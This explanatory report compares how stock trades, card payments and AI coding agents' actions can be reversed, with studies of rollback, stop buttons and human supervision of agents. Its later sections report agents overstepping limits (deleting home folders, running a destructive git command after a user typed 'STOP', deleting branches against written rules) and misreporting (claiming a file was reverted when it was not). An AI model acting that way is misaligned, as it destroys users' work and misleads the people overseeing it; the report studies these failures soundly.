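1. A member firm that entered a mistaken order files a written complaint within 30 minutes of the trade.
2. Nasdaq notifies the other side, generally within another 30 minutes, and can ask both firms for evidence.
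3. A Nasdaq official compares the trade with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it.
4. The official decides, generally within 30 minutes of the complaint and at the latest by the start of regular trading the next day. If the trade was clearly erroneous, the official voids it.

The price has to differ from the reference price by a minimum percentage.

| Reference price or event | Regular hours | Before 9:30 a.m. or after 4 p.m. |
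|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a stock last sold for $40 and a faulty program buys it for $43 in the evening, the trade stands because the price is 7.5% above the last sale. At $44, the price reaches the 10% threshold and the official can cancel the trade.

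Carelessness alone isn't grounds for reversing a trade. According to an older Nasdaq guide, a firm's "simple assertion" that it made a mistake may not establish that a trade was clearly erroneous. The firm on the other side may have made no mistake, and it needs some assurance that an ordinary trade will stand.

The short deadline also protects the other side of the trade. If traders had all day to complain, they could wait to see which way the price moved and report only the mistakes that had cost them money. They did have all day until a change that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered in 1998 cut the period to 30 minutes. Nasdaq also charges $250 for each failed complaint after a firm's first two in a month.

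### The crash of May 6, 2010

Shortly after 2:30 p.m. on May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC (2010), found that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, some to one cent. This was possible partly because of "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that dealers post to meet a duty to quote and never expect anyone to accept.

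The exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those before the fall. About 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets and trade like a single stock.

For a stock that had been trading at $40, this meant a sale at $16 was canceled and a sale at $16.50 stood. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place. For an event affecting so many stocks, their rules required only that the threshold be at least 10%. The SEC (2010) criticized this process as neither clear nor transparent. Traders couldn't know which of their trades would stand until the exchanges announced the percentage. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the announcement was late because the exchanges needed time to agree on the figure.

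Canceling a trade can also hurt someone who has acted on it. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the price drop and sells them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $23,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at the recovered price of $40, which turns the profit into a $2,000 loss.

Four of the nine groups and individuals who sent the SEC comments therefore wanted exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. If the exchange raised the purchase price to $28, the trader in the example would still have the shares to deliver and would make $10,000. Another wanted trades cancelled only in extraordinary circumstances and more effort put into preventing bad ones.

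The SEC instead approved fixed thresholds as a first step, including the 30% threshold for events with 20 or more stocks. Fixed thresholds made outcomes more predictable, but one commenter warned that a trader could exploit them by deliberately causing an erroneous trade in one more stock, pushing an event from the 10% category into the 30% one so that more bad trades would stand.

### Why exchanges also stop trading

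In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that pause trading in a large company's stock if its price moves 10% or more within five minutes. The pause stops further trades while people and programs work out what the stock is worth, but it leaves completed trades in place, so nobody loses a position they were relying on.

The crash provided some evidence that even a very short interruption can help. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index for five seconds, and the price rebounded when trading resumed. One episode can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but five seconds of lost trading is unlikely to have done as much harm as the crash.

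Since 2013, exchanges have also used price bands, which block any trade too far from a stock's recent price. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), if a stock's price reaches the edge of its band and stays there for 15 seconds, its main exchange has to pause trading. The pause allows for the possibility that the stock's value has really changed.

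Price bands have largely replaced trade cancellation during regular hours. In a filing published by the SEC (2022), Nasdaq argued that bands could offer "superior protection" because they prevent erroneous trades. Officials now review regular-hours trades only in a few situations, such as when a security has no bands, an exchange's system lets through a trade outside the bands, or the reference price was wrong. Otherwise, traders know that a trade inside the bands will stand.

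US exchanges plan to trade stocks for 23 hours a day, and the SEC expects price bands to also apply overnight from December 6, 2026. The bands will run from 20% below the lower of two evening reference prices to 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $50 and trades at $46 at 7:45 p.m., the overnight limits are $36.80 and $60. Reaching a limit won't trigger an automatic pause, but the main exchange can halt the stock for the rest of the night. Nasdaq will also still be able to cancel trades in its night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

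### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital was a US broker whose systems handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs sent millions of orders that nobody wanted. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened:

1. Knight was installing new code on eight servers. A technician missed one, which kept an old function that the company had stopped using in 2003.
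2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth ran the old function.
3. A change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how many shares had been bought or sold. The server therefore kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete.
4. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

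Most of these trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but canceled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Shares in Wizzard Software, one of the companies affected, had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. Few of the others moved nearly as far. The SEC counted 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight was responsible for over half the trading. Because so many stocks were involved, the threshold for cancellation was probably 30%, so most of Knight's trades were at prices the rules treated as acceptable. Knight's mistake was in the number of trades, which a price test can't detect.

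Knight had to get rid of the shares by trading in the opposite direction. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, reported a loss of $440 million, which the SEC later put at more than $460 million. That is about $10 million for each minute the program ran. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

People at Knight had a chance to stop the faulty program. An internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but staff didn't normally review such messages. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem, didn't display the limits, and couldn't block new orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause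 while the program continued to trade.

In one attempted repair, they rolled back the seven servers where the new code was working. Removing that code made the problem worse because it let the old function run on those servers too. The earlier state was not safe, because customers' orders now switched on the old function, which Knight had not retested since the 2005 change.

Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said that trading pauses and clear cancellation rules had helped limit the event's impact (quoted in CMS's *SEC*, 2012). They may have done so for the market as a whole, but they did not protect Knight. The company later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule. This rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset financial limit before they reach an exchange.

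### How a card chargeback works

Card networks can give buyers much more time, because other people rarely build on a single purchase within minutes. A chargeback takes a payment back from the merchant through the banks. Suppose Ines buys a desk lamp for her apartment with a personal credit card, and it never arrives. Details differ between Visa, Mastercard and other networks, but the usual steps are:

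1. Ines complains to the bank that issued her card. Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days, which for missing goods usually run from the expected delivery date.
2. Her bank checks whether the complaint fits one of the network's categories, such as fraud, a duplicate charge, or goods that were missing or not as described. If it does, the bank files the dispute.
3. The merchant's bank takes the disputed amount from the merchant, usually with a fee.
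4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence within a few weeks, such as a delivery record or a copy of the order.
5. Ines's bank considers the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network can decide the case and charge the loser for doing so.

If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank normally has to cover the refund, so Ines is protected even if the merchant has no money left. Keeping records on her own computer could not give her that protection.

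The law also limits what consumers can lose. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use and has 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error to dispute it in writing. Debit card holders have less protection. They owe at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 if they report it later. If they still haven't reported it 60 days after receiving a statement, they can lose everything taken from then until they do. In the European Union, the usual limit for unauthorized payments is €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. Businesses generally have weaker rights, so Ines would have to check her shop's contract with its bank.

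Instant bank transfers have no chargeback, so a sender depends on the recipient to return the money. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The reimbursement doesn't reverse the transfer, so the fraudster may still have the money, and it doesn't cover a customer who simply paid an honest company too much.

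Cryptocurrency payments usually involve no bank that could be made to cover a loss. The companies behind some stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency) can freeze them, but freezing a token doesn't automatically return it to its former owner. A currency like Bitcoin has no company behind it that can freeze it.

### Who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing?

Card companies began preparing for purchases by AI agents in 2025. That April, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which both give an agent a substitute for the card number that can have its own restrictions. In September, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's permission in digitally signed "mandates". One type contains the user's instructions and limits for purchases made while the user is away. Another records the user's approval of an exact basket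 of goods and its price.

These records can show whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but they are less useful when the instructions were vague. Suppose Ines tells her agent to buy a lamp for her desk for up to €60.

| What goes wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses her card details through another agent | The merchant or a bank, because Ines authorized nothing |
| The lamp never arrives | The merchant, as with any other purchase |
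| The agent pays €90 | Uncertain, though a signed limit of €60 would help Ines |
| The agent buys a €55 floor lamp | Ines, unless she can return it |

In the last case, the merchant received a valid order and delivered what it promised. The purchase doesn't fit the usual categories for a chargeback, and it would be hard to call unauthorized. Under US credit card rules, that depends on whether the person who used the card had the holder's authority. The rules on electronic transfers, which cover debit cards, generally don't protect consumers from someone they have given access to their account. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court might not apply that exception to it directly. But if the court treats the agent as Ines's own tool, then Ines made the purchase herself.

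Contract law leads to a similar result. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets people escape some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. This exception doesn't extend to mistakes made by the buyer's own agent. Ines might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on its terms of service, but she would have to pursue it separately from the card payment.

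Ines would be better off relying on a right to return goods. Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent misunderstood something. She might have to pay for the return, and the right doesn't cover custom-made goods or a hotel booked for particular dates.

### What a file checkpoint doesn't need

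Restoring a file on Ines's own computer is simpler because she is the only person involved.

| | Her own file | Stock trade open to review | Card purchase | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Ines | An exchange official | Her bank, then possibly the card network | Usually the recipient |
| How long does she have? | Until the saved copy expires | Usually 30 minutes | Often about 120 days | No guaranteed period |
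| Who loses if it succeeds? | Nobody else | Whoever gained from the wrong price | Usually the merchant | The recipient, who has to agree |

Someone has to adjudicate a disputed transaction because the two sides want different outcomes and may disagree about the facts. An agent can restore a file without permission, but it would be a poor judge of whether a merchant should repay the person it works for. Checkpoints expire to save storage, whereas complaints have a deadline so that the other side knows when it can safely spend the money or resell the shares. This is why stock trades become final much sooner than retail purchases.

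The party that would lose from a reversal also needs protection. Exchanges let ordinary trades stand even when one side made them by accident, and merchants can contest a chargeback with evidence. Without such limits, buyers could treat every purchase as provisional and shift the cost of their agents' mistakes onto merchants, who would presumably raise prices or refuse orders from agents.

Institutions therefore offer the least help with the mistake Ines has most reason to expect from an agent, which is a valid purchase of the wrong thing, at a normal price, from an honest seller. Even where she can reverse it, she has to notice in time, and a run that places many small orders could create dozens of separate disputes. Knight's loss suggests it would be better to put the control before each payment goes through. A limit on total spending, enforced by the card issuer at that point, would stop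 a repeating agent without anyone having to watch it, and would leave no merchant to repay.

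## How often does recovery work when people use it?

Companies that make coding agents rarely publish figures on how well their undo and stop buttons work. Most of the public evidence comes from people who reported problems with them in GitHub issues, which are public requests for a product's developers to fix something. Two studies from November 2026 draw on such posts. Hapuarachchi graded the evidence on recovery in 50 systems, and Yan reconstructed 30 incidents in detail.

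### What 128 reports describe

The 50 systems are 26 coding harnesses, 12 open-source platforms for long-running agents, and 12 research prototypes. For each system, Hapuarachchi searched for evidence on eight recovery mechanisms and graded the strongest evidence found.

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| L0 | None found |
| L1 | Documentation describes the mechanism |
| L2 | An example, test or tutorial demonstrates it |
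| L3 | A paper or benchmark measures it |
| L4 | An identifiable person reports using it in a real run |

An L4 grade means someone used the mechanism, whether or not it helped, so Hapuarachchi also recorded whether the run recovered. A separate scale, from E0 to E5, rates the evidence that people use the system as a whole. Eleven of the 12 prototypes, including Atomix, reached only E1, which covers benchmarks and demonstrations.

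All 128 reports of real use therefore concern the other 38 systems. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partially in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Automatic retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |
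| Compensation for outside effects | 0 | 0 |

Each report represents one mechanism in one product, so the 15 rollback reports come from 15 products. A product with hundreds of complaints about undo counts the same as a product with one.

Resuming failed in 13 cases and partly worked in another 13. Typically, users had to delete leftover lock files before a session would resume, or the session came back without its settings. Logs had the best results and never failed outright, because a saved transcript helped people work out what had gone wrong. Those people still did much of the recovery themselves, since a log doesn't restore anything.

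Two of the rollback cases show that undo can work as designed and still lose the user's work or leave unwanted edits in place. An Aider user ran the undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Aider's preliminary commits should prevent this, so the user may have had an older version or changes that those commits didn't cover. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that reverting removed the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents. Claude Code has a similar documented gap, and Cursor confirmed one in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a 2026 thread on its forum.

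Approval and interruption resulted in seven full recoveries and nine failures. Some people stopped an agent stuck in a loop. But one Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" to get past a stalled package installation, then saw the agent run a delete command on their home folders.

Hapuarachchi, who helped develop one of the research prototypes, found no product that compensates for an agent's effects on outside services. Two platforms, Langflow and Letta, clean up records they wrote earlier when a later step fails, but that wouldn't undo a payment or an email.

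### Why these figures aren't a failure rate

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all 50 systems without seeing each other's work. They agreed on 298 of the 400 grades for individual mechanisms. AI agents then resolved the disagreements using the study's written rules. Hapuarachchi was the only person to check every final grade and outcome against its source. In 35 cases, the two models agreed that someone had used a mechanism but disagreed about the outcome, so the split between full, partial and failed recovery is less certain than the number of reports.

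The larger problem is that people seldom open a GitHub issue to say that undo worked, and GitHub issues are the only evidence from users for 98 of the 128. Suppose 10,000 people roll back in a month and it works for 9,900 of them. If 20 of the other 100 open an issue, and one satisfied user describes a success in public, the record contains one full recovery in 21 reports, or about 5%, although rollback worked 99% of the time. The study's rules also exclude general statements of habit, so a user's statement that undo works for them every day doesn't count.

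Vendors could supply figures on how often recovery works, but Hapuarachchi found that harness developers seldom measure it. Bui writes that OpenDev's users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so operations, which suggests that people use the feature but doesn't show how often it succeeds. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from 707 repositories, puts undoing an agent's work and refusing it in one category, so it doesn't provide a separate rate for undo.

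Rollback looks better in laboratory tests, at least when the saved copy is complete. In crash tests by Wu, Chang and colleagues, restoring both files and running programs always worked. When they restored only the conversation and files and let a live model continue, it solved 34% of 50 command-line tasks that it had solved without a crash. Replaying its original actions from the same kind of incomplete copy solved 48%. The live model may have done worse because it tried to repair what was missing and disturbed other things.

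*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reports controlled tests of five frameworks for building agents, using scripted workflows with no AI model. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph didn't repeat recorded work after a pause for approval, but it did after a forced crash. Khan also had several processes answer a single approval request at the same moment, and the approved action usually ran once for each process. If two copies of a harness received Ines's approval for a €200 deposit at the same moment, her supplier could get €400.

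*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, 2026) studied 433 deployed agent systems and predicted which would lose their saved state or break some other guarantee when their hosting platform disrupted them. In tests on 12 of these systems, 14 of the 16 predicted failures occurred, and all seven guarantees expected to hold did. Only about two in three of the developers' fixes fully restored the guarantee.

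These tests don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use, but they make it unlikely that only a few users have the problems described in the complaints.

### When people notice and what stopping achieves

Yan searched the public issues of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, ranked 1,161 candidates, and screened 106. In each of the 30 resulting episodes, an agent did something consequential that the user hadn't expected, or a control failed when the user relied on it.

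| When the person noticed | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| Afterward, but before further effects | 5 |
| Only after damage had occurred | 16 |

The zero partly reflects how Yan chose the episodes. Someone who reads a dangerous command and refuses it has no damage to report, so the case wouldn't qualify. The table therefore can't show that approval never works, but in these incidents even people who noticed a problem usually had something to repair.

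Stopping the agent or otherwise intervening fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Nobody tried to intervene in five, and the outcome of the remaining three is unknown. One researcher classified all the episodes and didn't do a planned consistency check, so a few could be misclassified.

A Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits nobody had requested and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then ran a git command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. The command discards uncommitted edits, whoever made them. The user wanted the agent to do nothing more, but it apparently took the message as a request to undo its edits. A stop button can halt the harness directly, without relying on the model to interpret a typed message.

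For some users, Yan writes, the question was "which version of the state is real?" One Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown, finished the work and carried on. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. The user didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that had already had real effects.

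Yan traced a similar fault in Codex to its source code. When a user resumed a task, the screen showed an old part of the conversation. The later work was still on the disk, but anyone who trusted the screen might have repeated that work. The code that read the saved records couldn't read a usage figure stored with a decimal point, so it skipped that record and lost its position in the history. Developers merged a fix on September 2, 2026, but it didn't repair histories that were already stuck, and some users edited the saved files by hand.

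Recovery usually took at least moderate effort when the reports described it. Yan rated the effort as low in one episode, moderate in 11, high in five and extreme in two. The other 11 reports didn't document the effort.

### Stop buttons that undo, and undo buttons that delete

Users on Cursor's forum have reported similar failures, many of which the company confirmed. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, a user of a November 2025 version complained that pressing stop discarded everything the agent had done since the last prompt. They sometimes didn't notice until several prompts later, when old bugs came back. Cursor called it "a real problem". In *Stopping agent reverts changes*, another user had started committing to git before pressing stop. People who expect to lose half an hour of good work will presumably hesitate to interrupt, even when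 they see something wrong.

Undo sometimes left an agent's changes in place and sometimes deleted files. According to *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Cursor's revert button failed to restore files properly for some users in May 2026. *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* describes another bug, which made the conversation look reverted while the files stayed modified. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, Cursor acknowledged that undo had deleted a few users' files instead of restoring their earlier contents. Users of Google's coding product Antigravity described the same problem in *Bug Report*, and one of them recovered the files because they were in git. Cursor repeatedly advised users to commit to git before starting an agent or rolling back its work. This is good advice, but it means users need a second recovery method in case the built-in one fails.

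A dependable stop is also hard to build. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) specifies that after someone presses stop, the harness should start no new tool or model requests, close open approval requests, and stop any helper agents. The model also needs an accurate account of what happened. If the harness reports an approval request closed by the stop as a refusal, the model may treat this as an objection to the action when the person only wanted a pause. The developers' own harness failed one of its stop tests once in ten grouped runs, and they couldn't find the cause.

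### What people couldn't see

Only three of Yan's 30 episodes involved a control that failed even though the person had understood it correctly. In 17, the control existed and worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. The recovery feature itself was at fault in five episodes, all among these 17. In another five, people relied on a written instruction as if the software would enforce it, and in the last five they didn't know about something the agent or product could do.

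The Kilo Code case fits this pattern. Its revert function worked as designed, but the button carried no warning that the subagents' edits would stay. Similarly, in the "STOP" case, the user had no warning that stopping might lead to a rollback. Making these functions more reliable wouldn't have prevented either loss, but clearly explaining their effects might have.

Better labels wouldn't fix ordinary defects such as Cursor's revert bug. They also wouldn't have helped a Gemini CLI user who had written rules against deleting git branches. The program listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

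Still, a product can easily list what a rollback covers. Replit's *data recovery* page describes a confirmation dialog that lists what will return to an earlier state, including the files, the development database and the agent's memory. According to the page, a rollback never changes the production database. With a dialog like that, Ines would know before clicking that she needed a separate backup of her customer table. Yan recommends a similar preview for resuming, so that users can see what an agent will repeat before they press Continue.

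### Asking the agent to repair the damage

Someone whose rollback is missing or incomplete may ask the agent to fix its own mistake. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have reverted the file, but the changes were still there. This was one of 547 safety failures that the researchers confirmed in GitHub issues, 170 of which involved data loss.

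Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested repair systematically in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from just after each error. A full recovery meant finishing the task and repairing the error without damaging other data. In tasks with a simulated customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the error.

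| Help the agent received | Full recoveries by the best model, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% |
| The location of the error | 16% |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 27% |

These rates include some errors that nobody could have repaired. When it had a plan, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 54% of the errors with a known fix. But the second row applies when a user only tells the agent that something went wrong.

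Restoring a saved copy worked better than asking a model to write an undo in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), which tested both on changes to an agent's own instructions. After the saved instructions were restored, the agent's results matched its original ones about as closely as repeated runs of the unchanged agent matched each other, with an agreement score of 0.95. When a model wrote the undo without seeing the old instructions, the score was about 0.16 lower.

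An agent can also finish its task without repairing the error. In SecondChance's simulation of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's checks left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. A person who checked only whether the agent had done the task would have had no reason to roll anything back.

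## Do people watch less when reversal is cheap?

A restore button can change people's behavior before anyone presses it. If Ines believes she can undo anything, she may stop reading the agent's requests, leave the room sooner, or give the agent a vaguer task. Each makes her less likely to notice an error in time, which would cancel part of the protection the button gives. Road safety researchers call this risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is, even for seat belts and helmets.

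Software designers have often wanted undo to make people bolder. *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design* argues that users who fear an unrecoverable error become "overly timid and cautious", and describes an undo key in the document editor Etude meant to relieve that fear. Raskin goes further in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, saying designers should replace warnings before a deletion with undo after it. An agent's approval prompt is a similar warning, so his rule would remove it wherever undo works.

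### Less approval, more interruption

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It measured how many sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent never has to ask before acting, and how many turns the user interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
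| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Interruptions nearly doubled as users gained experience. If people were simply replacing supervision with rollback, both interruptions and approvals should have become rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to stop the agent later, while experienced users let it work and step in when something looks wrong. If that is right, experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

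Still, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision overall. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose Ines has 100 turns with five prompts each and refuses 3% of the prompts. She will refuse at least one action in about 14 turns (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%). If she also interrupts five other turns, she objects in 19. If she then switches to auto-approval and interrupts nine turns out of 100, she interrupts more often but objects about half as often. The example assumes that refusals fall evenly across turns and that Anthropic doesn't count them as interruptions, and either assumption could be wrong.

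Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people already had enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the result. Rollback is a poor substitute in most of these cases, because it can't recover the time lost when an agent is stuck or lacks a fact.

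### Do people object during a run or after it?

*SWE-chat* counts both interruptions and complaints about finished work. Its sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records what coding agents do and links it to the resulting commits in public GitHub projects. By September 2026, the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users.

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. A small language model labeled the prompts. In a test of separating pushback from other prompts, it agreed with human experts on 79 of 100, so the true pushback rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

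People therefore objected about ten times as often after a turn as during one. Most turns gave people little chance to interrupt, so this is weak evidence that review has largely replaced interruption. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and 90% ended within a minute and a half, so the averages mostly describe exchanges too short for anyone to leave the room. Ines's twelve-minute turn would be exceptionally long in this collection, and only about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

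Some interruptions came before there was anything to undo. Claude Code can draft a plan and ask to leave its planning mode. These requests made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but they were the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. The users had seen the plan and wanted something different before the agent changed any code. This is more like refusing approval than stopping a run halfway.

Pushback isn't always a request for rollback either. Someone who tells the agent that it misread a date format usually wants it to fix the format and continue from where it is. SWE-chat doesn't count requests to undo separately, so the 45.7% is weak evidence of how often people wanted an earlier state back.

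Giving agents more of the work doesn't seem to have made these users interrupt less. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the interruption rate stayed fairly stable. But the later sessions include many new projects, and about 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own code, so this pattern may not hold for developers in general.

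The collection may be missing the sessions that matter most for undo. If a user discards everything the agent did, there is no commit to link the log to, so the log never enters the collection.

### How people dealt with visible breakdowns

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects to study what happened after an agent went wrong. Of the sessions, 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. The rest are chat histories that developers exported with another tool, SpecStory, and published on GitHub.

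GPT-5.4 searched the conversations for breakdowns, defined as cases where the developer visibly corrected or resisted the agent. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 breakdowns. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

About 90.5% of the breakdowns led only to extra effort or lost trust for the developer. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleted uncommitted work. Tang and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as evidence that the agents are safe. Developers were correcting the agents as they went, before the errors could spread. If the developers had relied on rollback and stayed away for hours, more of the errors might have reached a live website or another company's service.

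The conversation showed how the breakdown ended in only 1,504 cases, or 9.3%.

| How the breakdown ended | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after the developer objected | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| The developer took over | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| The agent corrected itself | 2.4% | 3.8% |

"Took over" means the developers wrote in the chat that they had reverted, repaired or finished the work themselves. They did this most often when the agent had done more than they asked, in 13.3% of those cases where the outcome was known. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback in a prompt.

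That's plausible. If Ines's agent adds a loyalty program nobody wanted, removing it with one click is easier than listing the nine files it touched. But the logs don't record clicks, so the explanation is a guess. The 13.3% is also only about 20 breakdowns, assuming this type had a known ending about as often as the others. The study also leaves out developers who click undo without mentioning it, so it can't show how often people choose undo over a written correction.

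The higher takeover rate in code editors would fit the same explanation, because the files and the undo button are in the same window as the chat. But the two groups also used different agents for different kinds of tasks.

### What else could explain the figures?

None of these studies compares people who have undo with similar people who don't, so they don't show how undo affects supervision. Anthropic compared new and experienced users who had all signed up after September 19, 2025. Claude Code got checkpoints before the end of that month, so both groups had much the same undo available.

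Several other explanations fit at least half of Anthropic's result.

| Possible change with experience | Would approvals fall? | Would interruptions rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Users rely on undo and stop watching | Yes | No, they should fall |
| Users switch from approving to watching | Yes | Yes |
| Users get tired of prompts | Yes | Only if they object later instead |
| Users attempt harder tasks | Perhaps | Yes |
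| Dissatisfied users quit, leaving those who trust the agent | Yes | Probably not |

The explanation in the first row doesn't fit the data by itself, but it could still be partly right. Undo might make some users less attentive while harder tasks make others interrupt more, and neither effect would be visible in the average.

Direct evidence supports some of the alternative explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. They might turn the prompts off even if the product had no undo. New users in Anthropic's comparison also started with approvals switched on, so part of the shift may just be people finding the setting. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode, which lets the agent continue without asking the user about each action, the default on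 several plans. That change will reduce manual approval even among people who have never heard of checkpoints.

Better models can also reduce supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the opposite of the trend among experienced users, most likely because the agent needed less help.

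People also tend to be less involved in longer tasks. On Anthropic's public API, a person was involved in some way in up to 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, which tend to have too many steps to approve one by one.

### Does cheap undo make people plan less?

Laboratory experiments can keep the task the same and change only how hard it is to go back. In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) did this with the slide-jump puzzle, in which players rearrange pieces by sliding them into an empty space or jumping them over a neighbor. The researchers made undo harder to use without changing the ordinary moves. People planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves when undo was harder.

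A second experiment used the eight-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. This time the computer locked players out for a while after every move. The delay also led to more planning and shorter solutions, as did a delay in an office administration task in a third experiment.

O'Hara and Payne had predicted this from a trade-off. Thinking ahead takes effort, and so does trying a move and taking it back, so people think ahead less when moves are easy to try and undo. By that reasoning, an easy rollback should lead Ines to put less thought into her instructions, because she can see what the agent produces and start again.

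Fairly small inconveniences can change people's behavior. *The influence of goal state access cost on planning* reports an experiment in which 36 people arranged blocks to match a target pattern. Some of them could see the target only by moving the mouse and waiting 2.5 seconds. They planned more before they started and less while moving the blocks.

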